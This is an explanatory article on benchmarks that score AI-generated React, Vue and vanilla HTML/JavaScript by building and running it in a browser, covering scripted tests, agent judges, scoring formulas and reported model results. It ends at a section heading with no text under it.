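# Benchmarks that run AI-generated web front-end code in a browser: what they measure in React, Vue and plain HTML/JavaScript, and what they miss

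## What does it mean to test front-end code by running it?

The front end of a web application is the part that runs in the user's browser. It covers the page's text, pictures and layout, and how the page responds when someone clicks or types. Language models now write a lot of this code, and researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) to measure how well they do it. These benchmarks open the model's code in a real browser and grade what appears and how it behaves. What a score means depends on the details of this procedure, which depend in turn on how a web page works.

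### Pages, components and the build step

In a web page, HTML holds the content, CSS sets the appearance and JavaScript supplies the behaviour. When a browser loads an HTML file, it builds a tree of objects in memory, the Document Object Model or DOM, and uses that tree to display the page. Headings, paragraphs and the text inside them are all nodes in the tree. According to MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, a page of Mozilla's reference for web developers, JavaScript can read and change this tree. It can also attach event handlers to nodes, which are functions that run in response to events such as a user's click. A click can change the DOM completely while leaving the source file unchanged, so anyone who wants to know what the click did has to look at the DOM or the screen.

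Code that uses only these three languages is called vanilla. Many developers instead use a framework, a library that builds pages out of reusable components. A component is a piece of the interface with its own logic and appearance. According to React's *Quick Start*, components range in size from a single button to a whole page. React, Vue and Angular are the frameworks that matter most for these benchmarks. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 popularity figures of 39.5% for React, 17.1% for Angular and 15.4% for Vue.

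A small shopping cart shows the difference. It sells one product, a mug at $8, and has a button that adds another mug. In vanilla code:

```html
<button id="add">Add one</button>
<p>Quantity: <span id="qty">1</span></p>
<p>Total: $<span id="total">8</span></p>
<script>
  let qty = 1;
  document.querySelector("#add").addEventListener("click", () => {
    qty = qty + 1;
    document.querySelector("#qty").textContent = qty;
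    document.querySelector("#total").textContent = qty * 8;
  });
</script>
```

The same cart as a React component:

```jsx
import { useState } from "react";

export default function Cart() {
  const [qty, setQty] = useState(1);
  return (
    <>
      <button onClick={() => setQty(qty + 1)}>Add one</button>
      <p>Quantity: {qty}</p>
      <p>Total: ${qty * 8}</p>
    </>
  );
}
```

And in Vue, as a single-file component:

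```vue
<script setup>
import { ref } from "vue";
const qty = ref(1);
</script>

<template>
  <button @click="qty++">Add one</button>
  <p>Quantity: {{ qty }}</p>
  <p>Total: ${{ qty * 8 }}</p>
</template>
```

In the vanilla version, the click handler has to update the quantity and then, on a separate line, the total. Without that line, the quantity increases but the total stays at $8. In the React version, `qty` is state, a value that React stores. Calling `setQty` makes React run the `Cart` function again, which calculates the total from the new quantity. Vue tracks changes to the JavaScript state and updates the DOM when they happen, which Vue's *Introduction* calls reactivity. A stale total is harder to write in either framework, but a model can still produce one by storing the total as a second piece of state and failing to update it.

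Browsers cannot run the second and third versions as they stand. The HTML-like markup inside the React function is JSX, which a tool must first turn into ordinary JavaScript. Vue's *Single-File Components* specifies that a compiler must turn each such file into standard JavaScript and CSS. (Vue also works from plain JavaScript without this step, but not in the file format above.) This compilation is the build step, and it is stricter than a browser. HTML lets an author omit the closing `</p>` after the quantity, and the vanilla cart would still load normally. React's *Writing Markup with JSX* says that authors must close every tag and that a component must return a single outer element, which is why the React cart is wrapped in a pair of empty tags. If the code breaks either rule, the build stops before any page exists. Xiao and colleagues found that models did worse in frameworks than in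 vanilla code, partly because they had trouble with framework syntax.

Only the vanilla cart has an element with the id `total`, so a test that searches the DOM for that id would reject the other two carts even though they work. A test that presses the button labelled "Add one" and looks for "$16" anywhere on the page would accept all three.

### From the model's answer to a score

After a model writes the React cart, the code goes through a series of steps that *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) calls the build–render–interact pipeline.

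The benchmark's software must first extract the files from the model's answer. This can fail, for instance when the answer breaks off in the middle of a file. HTMLBench, the benchmark described in *HTMLCure* (2026), records malformed and truncated output at this point. Other benchmarks let the model write the files itself. In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) put models that write React inside a harness, which is software that lets a model read files, run commands and work in steps. The model can then install packages and try the build before submitting its code. In *Cookie-Bench*'s HTML setting, the model has no tools and returns one self-contained file, which needs no build.

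The benchmark next installs the packages that the project depends on (such as React), builds the project and starts a small web server. These steps produce a log, and a failure in any of them can end the evaluation. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026) describes the evaluator of a benchmark named Vision2Web, which starts each project in an isolated container and gives a project that is not running within ten minutes zero on every visual comparison and functional test. Under that rule, a cart that fails to build because of one unclosed tag scores the same as a missing cart. This is defensible, since a user could do nothing with either, but a low score may reflect one typing slip or many bad decisions, and only the build log shows which.

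If the server runs, the evaluator opens the page in a headless browser, which is a real browser controlled by a program, with no visible window. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) starts a fresh session with new account details for every sequence of actions it tests. Otherwise, if an earlier test left three mugs in a shopping cart, the next test would check for a total of $16, find $32, and wrongly fail the page.

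Running a page produces some evidence before anyone interacts with it. Yang and colleagues collect a full-page screenshot, traces of runtime errors and an inventory of the page's structure. The browser also logs script errors in its console, and *WebCoderBench* (2026) bases one of its scores on them.

The evaluator then interacts with the page. In *RefCraft* (2026), each task has its own script for Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from a program. The script scrolls, hovers, clicks and types, and takes a screenshot of each state it reaches. Separate measurements check, among other things, whether the controls change the page's state. HTMLBench's tests, described in *WebWorld* (2026), also press keys, resize the window and run JavaScript assertions, which are conditions the page must meet. Vision2Web's evaluator reloads pages, goes back in the history, and checks the address bar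 and the data the page has stored in the browser.

Yang and colleagues go further and record video and sound for the whole session. In their example, a static check confirmed that a Super Mario game had all its mechanics and gave it a high score. But the video showed that Mario could not jump far enough to clear the gap, which no single frame would reveal.

Each kind of evidence exposes some faults and is blind to others. For the cart:

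| Evidence | A fault it exposes | A fault it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Build log | An unclosed tag in the JSX | A total that never changes |
| Console errors | A click handler that looks for an element that does not exist | A wrong price in the multiplication |
| DOM state after a click | A total of $8 for two mugs | White figures on a white background |
| Screenshot | White figures on a white background | Whatever the next click would do |
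| Video | A total that updates two seconds late | Anything the tester never tried, such as reloading the page |

### The tasks and the graders

Benchmarks give models three kinds of work. In generation, the model writes a page from a description, a picture or a screen recording. In editing, it changes an existing page according to an instruction, such as to add a discount code to the cart. In repair, it fixes a faulty page, such as the cart whose total doesn't update.

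Xiao and colleagues express these tasks as mappings. Generation maps a design image to code, *I* → *C*. Editing maps the original image, the original code and a written instruction to new code, (*I*ₒ, *C*ₒ, *T*) → *C*ₙₑ𝓌. Repair maps the faulty code and a picture of the faulty page to repaired code, (*C*ₚ, *I*ₚ) → *C*ᵣ. Because their repair task includes no description of the problem, the model must also identify what is wrong. Lei and colleagues make repair easier by supplying a deliberately vague description. Definitions of editing vary too. *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), also includes tasks in which the model is given only a picture of the page, without its code. Two benchmarks that both report an "editing score" or a "repair score" may therefore have tested rather different tasks.

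Something then has to grade the result, and there are three main options:

- A scripted test is a fixed program. It presses "Add one", reads the total, and passes the cart if the answer is $16.
- A model judge is a language model that receives material somebody else has collected, such as code, logs and screenshots, and scores it, often against a checklist of separate requirements.
- An agent judge is a language model that operates the running page itself before it scores. It might press the button ten times, or reload the page to see whether the mugs are still there.

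Many benchmarks combine these methods. *RefCraft* uses a script to collect the screenshots and models to judge them. In *Vibe Code Bench* the steps are fixed in advance, as in a scripted test, but an agent carries them out by looking at the screen, so it doesn't need the total to have an id. HTMLBench uses a model judge to score only visual design and programs to score the other four parts.

All of these can produce a false pass, where the grader accepts a faulty page, or a false fail, where it rejects a sound one. A cart that handles two mugs correctly but not three is a false pass if the test clicks only once, and the React cart that lacks the expected id is a false fail.

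### From comparing code to operating the page

Running the page is a fairly recent practice. In *pix2code*, Beltramelli (2017) trained a neural network to turn a screenshot of an interface into code, and scored it without looking at the result on screen. The network wrote in a small layout language made for the purpose. The error rate counted the tokens (the units of that language) that differed from the expected sequence, and counted any difference in length as further error. On web pages, about 12% of tokens were wrong with the simplest decoding method. The measure was reasonable in that setting because a generator had produced every test picture from a known program in a tiny vocabulary, and the score ignored the wording of labels.

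Comparing code with a reference text stops being reasonable once a model may write any HTML. The three carts above share few lines but do the same thing, while changing `qty * 8` to `qty + 8` in the vanilla cart alters one character and breaks it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming benchmark HumanEval, found the same problem in ordinary programs, where wrong ones often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. HumanEval instead runs the code against tests, which is also how human developers judge code.

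Researchers first tested generated web pages by comparing pictures. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models screenshots of 484 real web pages and asked for code that would reproduce them. It rejected comparing the code as text because the same page can be written in many ways and a small change in the code can have a large effect on the screen. Its evaluator instead rendered the generated page, took a screenshot and compared it with the original. One score measured overall likeness with CLIP, a neural network that turns images into comparable lists of numbers. Four others matched blocks of text between the two screenshots and measured how much of the total block area was matched, how similar the wording was, how close the colours were, and how far each block had moved. The position score is 1 − max(|*x*q − *x*p|, |*y*q − *y*p|), where the coordinates are the centres of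 the two matched blocks on a scale from 0 to 1. A block that has moved down by a tenth of the page's height scores 0.9.

GPT-4o, then the best model in the comparison, scored 93.0 out of 100 for matched blocks and 85.5 for position. But similarity to a reference design is evidently different from quality. Human raters preferred pages by the slightly older GPT-4V to the originals in 64% of cases, while judging only 49% close enough to replace them.

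The larger problem is that a screenshot of the starting page doesn't show how the page behaves. The vanilla cart with `qty + 8` shows a correct total of $8 when it loads, so it would match its target design exactly, but it would charge $10 for two mugs. Zhao and colleagues report this gap in IWR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which models rebuild a page from a video. A visual score of 64.25% accompanied a score of 24.39% for interactive function.

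Benchmarks that test behaviour developed alongside the visual ones. *WebApp1K* (2024) set 1,000 problems in React, each a short user journey such as adding a comment to a post, and judged the code by unit tests that carried out the journey with a simulated server. *WebUIProof* (2026) credits FrontendBench, from 2025, with first making a standard procedure of generating code, rendering it in a sandbox and running automated test scripts. *Web-Bench*, which also tests behaviour, appeared the same year. Later benchmarks used agents as testers. At first the agents followed checks written by people, but in some newer benchmarks, such as Cookie-Bench, they choose what to try.

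*A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two objectives: reconstruction, where the rendered page should match a picture, and execution, where the running code should behave as intended. Reconstruction still dominates work on static designs, but some recent benchmarks focus almost entirely on execution. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) groups its tasks by the ability they test. The largest group, with 234 tasks (30.6%), tests whether business rules, physical mechanisms and algorithms are correct, while only 42 tasks test whether a static view represents its subject faithfully.

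## How do scripted browser tests score generated code?

A scripted test of the shopping cart, written for the browser-control tool Playwright, might look like this:

```js
import { test, expect } from "@playwright/test";

test("a second mug brings the total to $16", async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto("http://localhost:3000");
  await expect(page.locator("#total")).toHaveText("8");
  await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Add one" }).click();
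  await expect(page.locator("#total")).toHaveText("16");
});
```

The first line loads the functions `test`, which registers a named test, and `expect`, which sets a condition that must hold. Playwright then opens a fresh browser page and passes it to the test as `page`. `await` makes the program finish each step before it starts the next.

The `goto` line loads the cart from the local web server. The next line finds the element with the id `total` and requires its text to be exactly "8". Without this check, a cart that showed $16 from the start would pass. `getByRole` finds the button by its label. Playwright waits to click until the button is visible, enabled, no longer moving and not covered by anything else. The final check reads the total repeatedly, for up to five seconds by default, because many pages update after a short delay. If the text never becomes "16", the test fails with a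 message giving the expected and actual text.

### From passed tests to a score

*Web-Bench*, which ByteDance published in May 2025, applies tests of this kind to 50 projects of 20 tasks each, where each task builds on the code from the tasks before it. The React project, for example, is a blog that starts with simple components and has a router and a small game by the end. Engineers with five to ten years of experience designed the projects, and a senior engineer needs four to eight hours to complete one. A task has 3.6 test cases on average, and the model must pass them all.

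The evaluator sends the model the task and the project's current files, saves the files the model returns, builds the project and runs the tests. If the build or a test fails, the evaluator sends the model the error message and lets it try once more. If the second attempt also fails, the evaluator ends the project there.

This produces two scores. Pass@1 is the share of the 20 tasks that the model completed before its first failure. Pass@2 is the share it completed before failing both attempts at a task. If a model first fails at task 6, passes on the retry and continues until it fails task 16 twice, its pass@1 is 5/20 (25%) and its pass@2 is 15/20 (75%). Its pass@1 would still be 25% if it had completed every task after task 6 on the first attempt.

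Pass@1 usually means something different from Web-Bench's version. The HumanEval paper popularised pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent answers to a task is correct. If *c* out of *n* sampled answers pass the tests, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *k* = 1 this is *c*/*n*. A model that always solved 19 of 20 separate tasks but never the sixth would score 95% on this measure and 25% in Web-Bench, where only the five tasks before the failure would count. Web-Bench's pass@2 is also unusual because the model sees the error message before its second attempt.

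The stricter rule is defensible because a real project can't always build on a broken feature, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model had the same chance *p* of completing each task on the first attempt, independently of the others. Its expected pass@1 would be (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁰)/20, which is about 25% for *p* = 0.84 and 61% for *p* = 0.95. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but a model that scores 25% may well be completing most of the tasks it reaches.

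The best pass@1 in April 2025 was 25.1%, a best-of-five result from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. If the best of five runs counted for each project, the simple model above would produce this score with a *p* of only about 0.66. The comparison between vendors was also uneven, because Anthropic's models could receive 50,000 tokens of input and all the others 10,000. The software cut off anything beyond the limit. A finished reference project averages 1,948 lines, or about twice the smaller limit at a guess of ten tokens a line, so some models may not have received all of their own earlier code in the later tasks.

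In April 2026, the *Web-Bench* README still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25.1% as the best score. That model was several generations old by then, so the figure is best treated as a record of early 2025.

*FrontendBench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, has 148 separate tasks, including algorithm demonstrations, to-do lists, small games and charts. Of these, 90 are simple pages with basic interaction. The model returns HTML, and a script written with Puppeteer (another tool for controlling a browser) and Jest (a library for stating test conditions) operates the page. A task earns one point if every check passes and zero otherwise, so a to-do list with one faulty button scores zero, as a blank page would.

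For each application, a language model wrote an HTML page, and the team derived a detailed prompt and a matching test from it. Both therefore followed the structure of that one solution. To remove the worst mismatches, developers scored other models' pages by hand, and experts revised prompts and tests where those scores differed from the test results. In the June 2025 results, o3-mini ranked first, passing 83.11% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 ranked last with 66.89%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the scripted tests (75.00% to 70.27%), although human testers placed Gemini well above DeepSeek-R1.

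### A test that never opens a browser

WebApp1K prompts the model with the full tests that its code must pass. GPT-4o wrote two tests for each React task, one for success and one for failure (Cui, 2025, *Tests as Prompt*). In the blog example, the success test types "Great post!" into a box, presses Submit, and checks for exactly one call to a simulated server and a message that the comment went through. The failure test makes the server return an error and checks for a message about it.

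These tests run without a browser, normally in jsdom, a simulated DOM that has the page's tree of elements but computes no layout, so nothing has a real size or position. They draw the component with the `render` function, find elements through a library called Testing Library, and use `fireEvent` to send a click directly to the chosen element. If a banner covered the cart's "Add one" button, `fireEvent` would still click the button and the test would pass. The Playwright test above would wait for the banner to go away and fail if it didn't.

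WebApp1K's tests are fast and simple, and they do measure whether a model can follow a precise specification. By early 2025 the strongest models had little room to improve on it. OpenAI's o1-preview had a pass@1 of 95.2%. Cui then joined pairs of tasks so that one page had to pass four tests, and o1-preview fell to 65.2%, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 75%. In one joint task, o1-preview failed because its code didn't display the required words "Internal Server Error", although it had solved both halves separately. Syntax errors were rare, appearing in only 172 of 160,000 answers.

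### The problem of names

The Playwright test looks for the id `total`, which the React cart lacks, so it waits five seconds and wrongly fails the cart without clicking anything. Adding the id might not be enough, because a page that puts the dollar sign inside the same element would show "$8" instead of the "8" the test checks for.

The test can also produce a false pass. If a model writes a cart that doubles the total at every click, the first click takes the total from $8 to $16, as the test requires, but the second takes it to $32, when three mugs should cost $24. Adding a second click and a check for "24" to the test would expose this fault. The false fail is harder to fix, because whoever writes the test can't know which ids an unseen page will use.

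A test can avoid relying on ids by looking for the text "$16" anywhere on the page, but it can then give the wrong result. If the page has a banner reading "Two mugs for $16", a cart whose total is stuck at $8 passes because the banner contains the text. A cart that works correctly fails because two elements contain "$16" after the click, and Playwright reports an error when a check for one element matches two.

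Developers who test their own sites also have trouble with selectors, the expressions that pick out elements on a page. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, 2026) lists finding stable selectors and updating tests as the interface changes among the main burdens of browser testing. *ReproBreak* (2026) presents a dataset of selectors that stopped working in open-source web applications. Even when a feature stays the same, names generated by a tool can change. In an example from *ProgramDistill* (2026), a text box has the id `:r3:` in one build and `:r7:` in the next, but its label is still "Card title". *ProgramDistill* therefore records actions by role, label, visible text and similar properties that survive a rebuild.

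A benchmark has a harder version of the problem, because it must test pages by many models with a single script. The four benchmarks below deal with it in different ways:

| Benchmark | Where the tests run | How the tests and the page agree on names | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Bench | Real browser | The task dictates ids and classes | All tests of a task, if no earlier task has failed |
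| FrontendBench | Real browser | The prompt dictates ids and classes | All tests of a task |
| WebApp1K | Probably a simulated DOM | The model sees the tests | Both tests of a task |
| HTMLBench | Real browser | The tests avoid names specific to one page | Each test, by weight |

The most direct solution is to dictate the names in the task. Web-Bench's calculator task, for example, asks for an input element with the id `display`, and a layout task asks for blocks with the classes `header`, `footer` and `content`. The team also ran a model through each project to find tests that were too strict or too lax. These steps make the verdicts more reliable, but dictating names changes the task. People who ask for a calculator don't usually specify its ids, and a calculator that works correctly but has an input with the id `screen` fails at once.

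An experiment by Cui gives some idea of how much such mismatches can lower scores. For seven of the weaker models, Cui changed the tests to accept the code's own wording, an older version of React, or a module that the original tests hadn't allowed for. Llama 3.1 405B's pass@1 rose from 30.2% to 88.5%, and Llama 3 8B's from 6.8% to 65%. Wording was only one of the three adjustments, so it doesn't explain the whole increase, and tests adapted to the code are lenient. Still, each adjustment changed only a single statement, and gains of this size suggest that much of the failing code did roughly what the task required. The original failures may still have been fair, because the models could see the exact wording.

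HTMLBench's tests, by contrast, avoid names that belong to one implementation. Its results are newer than those above, and the scores are oddly close together. *HTMLCure* reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.4 passed 42.7% of the 6,000 tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39.8%, and Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, passed 35.4%. The last two are only about four points apart here, but 38 points apart on MiniAppBench, a separate benchmark of small applications, where Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.3 and Qwen3.5-4B averaged 48.2. HTMLBench's tests may check for things that few pages of any quality provide, or they may fail sound pages from strong and weak models alike. Its separate interactivity score raises the same doubts. Every model received between 0.9 and 1.4 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with how differently these models perform elsewhere.

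### When a model writes the tests

Benchmarks increasingly rely on language models to write the tests as well as the pages. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InterWebCoder*, describe in unusual detail how this goes wrong. They wanted many pages with matching tests to train a model on. An agent carried out 2,058 tasks on 275 real websites, such as following a company on a professional network, and recorded each action and the resulting screen. A coding agent then rebuilt each page in clean code, and a model wrote a Python test for it. To keep each page and its test consistent, a specification assigned every relevant element a test ID, an attribute such as `data-testid="follow-button"` that lets tests find the element.

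Even with a shared specification, most first drafts didn't fit together. In a sample of 249 tasks, only 39 pairs of page and test passed, or 15.66%. The other 210 failed for these reasons:

| What went wrong | Where the fault lies | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The page lacks a required ID or uses it twice | Page | 50 |
| An element is missing, hidden or disabled when the test needs it | Page | 17 |
| The test misuses an element, such as by choosing an option from something that isn't a dropdown | Test | 40 |
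| The test departs from the specified actions, order or targets | Test | 3 |
| The test omits a required element or refers to one outside the specification | Test | 1 |
| An action or check fails and no fixed rule can tell why | Page or test | 99 |

Almost half of the failures are in the last row. A cart whose total changes after six seconds would belong there, since either the page is too slow or the test times out too soon. A benchmark that ran these first-draft tests unchecked would have counted all 210 failures against the page, including at least 44 in which the test was at fault.

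Showing the test's writer the relevant parts of the page's code cut the number of misused elements from 40 to 13 and raised the pass rate to 28.92%. A repair procedure helped much more, with 91.16% of the page-and-test pairs passing after up to four rounds. The procedure used fixed rules to decide whether the page or the test was at fault, asked a model to judge the unclear cases, corrected only the faulty half and ran the pair again.

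That figure measures whether a page agrees with its test, not whether the page is correct. If a repair changes the test to match a page's wrong behavior, the pair passes. The team guarded against this by requiring the replayed screens to look at least 90% like the recorded ones on average, but a wrong total in small print would barely change the similarity score. Some of these errors may be tolerable in training data, but a benchmark built the same way would need people to check the tests.

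### Training models on test results

Scripts are attractive for training because they are fast. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many versions of a page, each version gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. Scoring one version took 2.08 seconds with the scripts of Xiao, Dai and colleagues, compared with 130.01 seconds for a method that uses an agent to operate the page.

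Missing IDs lower the scores here too, because the model being trained sees only pictures of the page before and after each action, not the test or its list of IDs. On 80 held-out examples, Qwen3.5-9B, the model before this training, included 6.89% of the required IDs and passed 0.75% of the test steps, although 97.5% of its answers were complete and could run. The 0.75% score is therefore very weak evidence of whether the pages worked.

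In the first stage of training, the model imitated verified pages, with double weight on the IDs. In a trial with 200 training examples of mixed length, the share of IDs present rose to 85.8%, so the model had evidently learned the training set's naming patterns. But it passed only 14.1% of the steps. Missing IDs had hidden other faults, and only 22.5% of the answers contained every ID their test needed.

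Two outside benchmarks, IWR-Bench and Vision2Web, can show whether the full training taught more than names, because they use models to find elements on the page and give no advantage for having the right IDs. Imitation alone lowered the functional score from 20.62 to 15.77 on IWR-Bench and from 42.19 to 37.17 on Vision2Web. After reinforcement learning, with half the reward from passed tests and half from visual similarity, the scores rose to 46.38 and 59.31. Training on tests that depend on names can therefore improve how a model's pages behave, even though the same tests would be a poor way to compare models that have never seen the names. The trained 9-billion-parameter model scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger general model (44.83 and 58.99), but far below GPT-5.6 Luna (80.00 and 76.04).

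## How do AI agents score a generated website by using it?

An agent judge finds the shopping cart button and reads the cart's total much as a person would, so a benchmark can use the same plain-language tests on pages that share no code.

### A browser agent with prescribed tests

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebGen-Bench*, collected 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, between 4 and 11 for each site. Every case prescribes an action and an expected result. For the cart, it might be to press "Add one" once and expect a total of $16. GPT-4o drafted the cases from the requests, and two doctoral students corrected them. A browser agent called WebVoyager then carries out the action on the finished site and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. If it runs out of steps, a further prompt forces it to decide. A YES earns one point and a PARTIAL half a point:

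accuracy = (*N*yes + 0.5 × *N*partial) / *N*total

In May 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had the best result of the general-purpose models, with 24.7% YES and 6.2% PARTIAL, for an overall score of 27.8%. It ran in Bolt.diy, an open-source website builder. Scores varied widely with the harness. DeepSeek-V3 scored 20.8% in Bolt.diy, but 14.1% in Aider and 9.0% in OpenHands, which are both general coding harnesses. Many of the sites it built in Aider never started, so 30.1% of the test cases there failed before the agent could click anything.

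The 647 cases also include requirements about appearance, such as a background colour, and these are much easier to meet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.0% on the design cases and 17.1% on the functional ones. (GPT-4o rates each site's overall look separately, from 1 to 5.)

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In *TeleGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands to build the sites, which passed 399 of the 647 test cases (61.7%) in the October 2026 results. One round of repair raised this to 67.7%, or 76.2% when the repairing model also received a summary of what had happened inside the page during each test. But the repairing model had access to the expected results of the tests used to score it, so 61.7% is the better figure to compare with the 2025 scores. That comparison is still inexact because the browser agent also ran on a newer model.

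### How WebCompass grades a page

WebCompass gives its judge more freedom than this. It has 326 generation tasks, of which 123 start from text, 109 from images and 94 from video. Each task requires the model to return a complete project.

The text tasks began as requests from WebGen-Bench and other collections. Many were vague, so a language model expanded them into design documents that describe the content, interactions and appearance. This makes grading more consistent, but the tasks mostly measure how well a model follows a detailed specification rather than how well it infers what a user wants from a vague request. The image tasks supply several screenshots. Some show a main page and two of its subpages, with coloured boxes around the links to those subpages, and others show successive states of an interactive page. The video tasks supply a recording of somebody using a page.

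Grading has four stages. Before the judge opens the page, a language model writes a checklist of 10 to 16 items from the task alone. Each item has a short sequence of actions, an expected result, a maximum score and a list of deductions. In an example 12-point item for an online chess game, the judge clicks the white pawn on e2. The page loses four points if it doesn't highlight the pawn, four if it doesn't mark the squares the pawn can move to, two if the move has no animation and two if the move is wrong. The checklist then stays fixed, so the judge can't add criteria to suit the page.

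In the second stage, the judge reads the project's code to find the main controls, opens the site in a headless browser, and works through the checklist by clicking, typing and scrolling. It saves screenshots, console messages and copies of the DOM as it goes. Lei and colleagues built the judge from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the default model.

The third stage deals with the problem of names. The judge writes small JavaScript tests for the checklist items, and when one fails, it reads the page's code to find out why. For the React cart, its first and second attempts might look like this:

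```js
// First attempt: fails, because no element has this id
document.querySelector("#total").textContent.includes("16")

// Second attempt: a new locator, the same requirement
document.querySelector("p:last-of-type").textContent.includes("16")
```

The judge may change the locator, which finds the element, but not the "16", because changing that could let a faulty cart pass. The instructions that Lei and colleagues print for the judge forbid changing the website but don't mention locators, so it is hard to know how strictly the judge follows this rule.

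In the last stage, the judge scores each item and gives reasons based on a screenshot, a test result or a console log. The evaluation discards any score without such evidence. Readers can therefore check a verdict against what the judge saw, although a screenshot taken at the wrong moment still meets the evidence requirement.

### From checklist items to a score

Each page receives three scores, one for each of WebCompass's axes: whether it runs, whether it meets the specification and whether it looks good.

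| Axis | Checklist items | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runnability | 1 | 10 | The page loads without errors or missing files |
| Spec Implementation | 6–10 | 60–70 | A chess piece shows its legal moves |
| Design Quality | 2–3 | 20–25 | Colours, spacing and text size suit the page |

An average Runnability score of 77 is not the percentage of sites that ran, because sites can get partial credit on the category's only item, which is worth ten points. A site loses five points for a JavaScript error and three for a missing file, so one that works perfectly except for a missing picture scores 70%.

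For the other two axes, the benchmark has to combine several items. It divides each item's score by its maximum to get a ratio *r*, and takes the harmonic mean of the *n* ratios:

score = *n* / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

Low ratios pull this mean down sharply, and a ratio of zero would make it impossible to calculate, so WebCompass counts a score of zero as one point. Suppose a page scores 10, 9 and 0 on three items worth ten points each. The ratios are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 3/(1 + 1.11 + 10), or about 0.25. The arithmetic mean, with the zero left unadjusted, would be 0.63.

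Lei and colleagues chose this formula so that a page couldn't make up for a broken feature by doing well elsewhere. That seems reasonable for a shop whose checkout doesn't work, but the penalty is severe. A page that gets full marks on seven of eight ten-point items and zero on the other scores 0.47. A second zero lowers the score to 0.31. Someone who sees a score of 0.47 could easily think that half the features were missing.

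Because the rule counts a zero as one point, the effect of a zero depends on the item's maximum. A zero on a two-point item counts as one half, and a zero on a one-point item counts as full marks. The checklists avoid the most extreme cases because specification items are worth 8 to 15 points, so a zero counts as between 0.07 and 0.125. Still, a page that loads and then fails every specification item scores about 10 out of 100. For any score above zero, the formula uses only the ratio of points earned to the maximum, so half marks on a 15-point core feature lower the score as much as half marks on an 8-point extra.

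Separate rules apply to pages that break. If the project doesn't build or start, it gets zero for specification and design. If it starts but some parts don't appear, the judge lowers the Runnability score in proportion, rates the design of whatever is visible and tests only the features it can reach. If the page crashes during use, the judge bases the Runnability and design scores on the first view and gives zero to every feature it can no longer test. Read literally, the last two rules are inconsistent, because a feature on a subpage that never appears is left out of the calculation, while the same feature counts as a failure if a crash makes it unreachable.

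### Which models did well, and what went wrong

These are the generation scores from April 2026 for seven of the ten models:

| Model | Runnability | Spec Implementation | Design Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.18 | 68.95 | 62.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.38 | 60.22 | 55.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.87 | 54.32 | 62.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 74.05 | 55.76 | 64.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.30 | 50.37 | 56.78 |
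| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 61.26 | 42.14 | 47.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 41.79 | 20.80 | 29.28 |

In May 2026, the project page of Lei and colleagues still listed the same ten models, although newer models have replaced all of the leading ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest specification score, was also the default judge, so it graded its own work.

The four strongest models are within about three points of each other on Runnability, but almost 15 points apart on Spec Implementation. They could fairly routinely produce a page that loaded, but not one that did everything in the design document. Qwen3-32B, an older text-only model, scored 56.28 for Runnability on the text tasks but 6.50 for Spec Implementation, which is lower than the score a page gets for loading and then failing every item.

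Harder tasks widen this gap. Gemini 3 Pro's specification score fell from 89.83 on easy tasks to 37.64 on hard ones, which have more complex user flows and more steps that depend on each other. The formula probably exaggerates the fall, because with eight ten-point items, a page missing one feature scores above 38 and a page missing two scores below it. The hard pages may therefore have contained most of what the task required.

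A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. When Gemini 3 Pro built each site four times and only the worst version counted, its specification score dropped from 56.90 to 39.80, while Runnability dropped only from 75.31 to 68.92. Some of the drop may come from inconsistent judging, since taking the lowest of four scores also favors scores that the judge set too low by mistake.

Lei and colleagues used a language model to classify every deduction by error type. For most models, missing features, together with resources that failed to load (such as pictures, fonts and outside libraries), accounted for roughly 40% to 55% of the errors. These failures and console errors dominated in weaker models. Stronger models made fewer of them, so layout and styling problems were a larger share of their errors.

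The errors also varied with the type of input. Models mostly left features out when working from text, more often got the layout or colours wrong when working from images, and made a mixture of these errors on video tasks. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B, which reasons at length before it answers, was slightly better than the ordinary version at producing pages that run, but its specification score was seven points lower because it omitted more features. Lei and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning pushes the requirements too far back in the model's input. They didn't test this, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B showed no such loss.

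### Checks that adapt to each page

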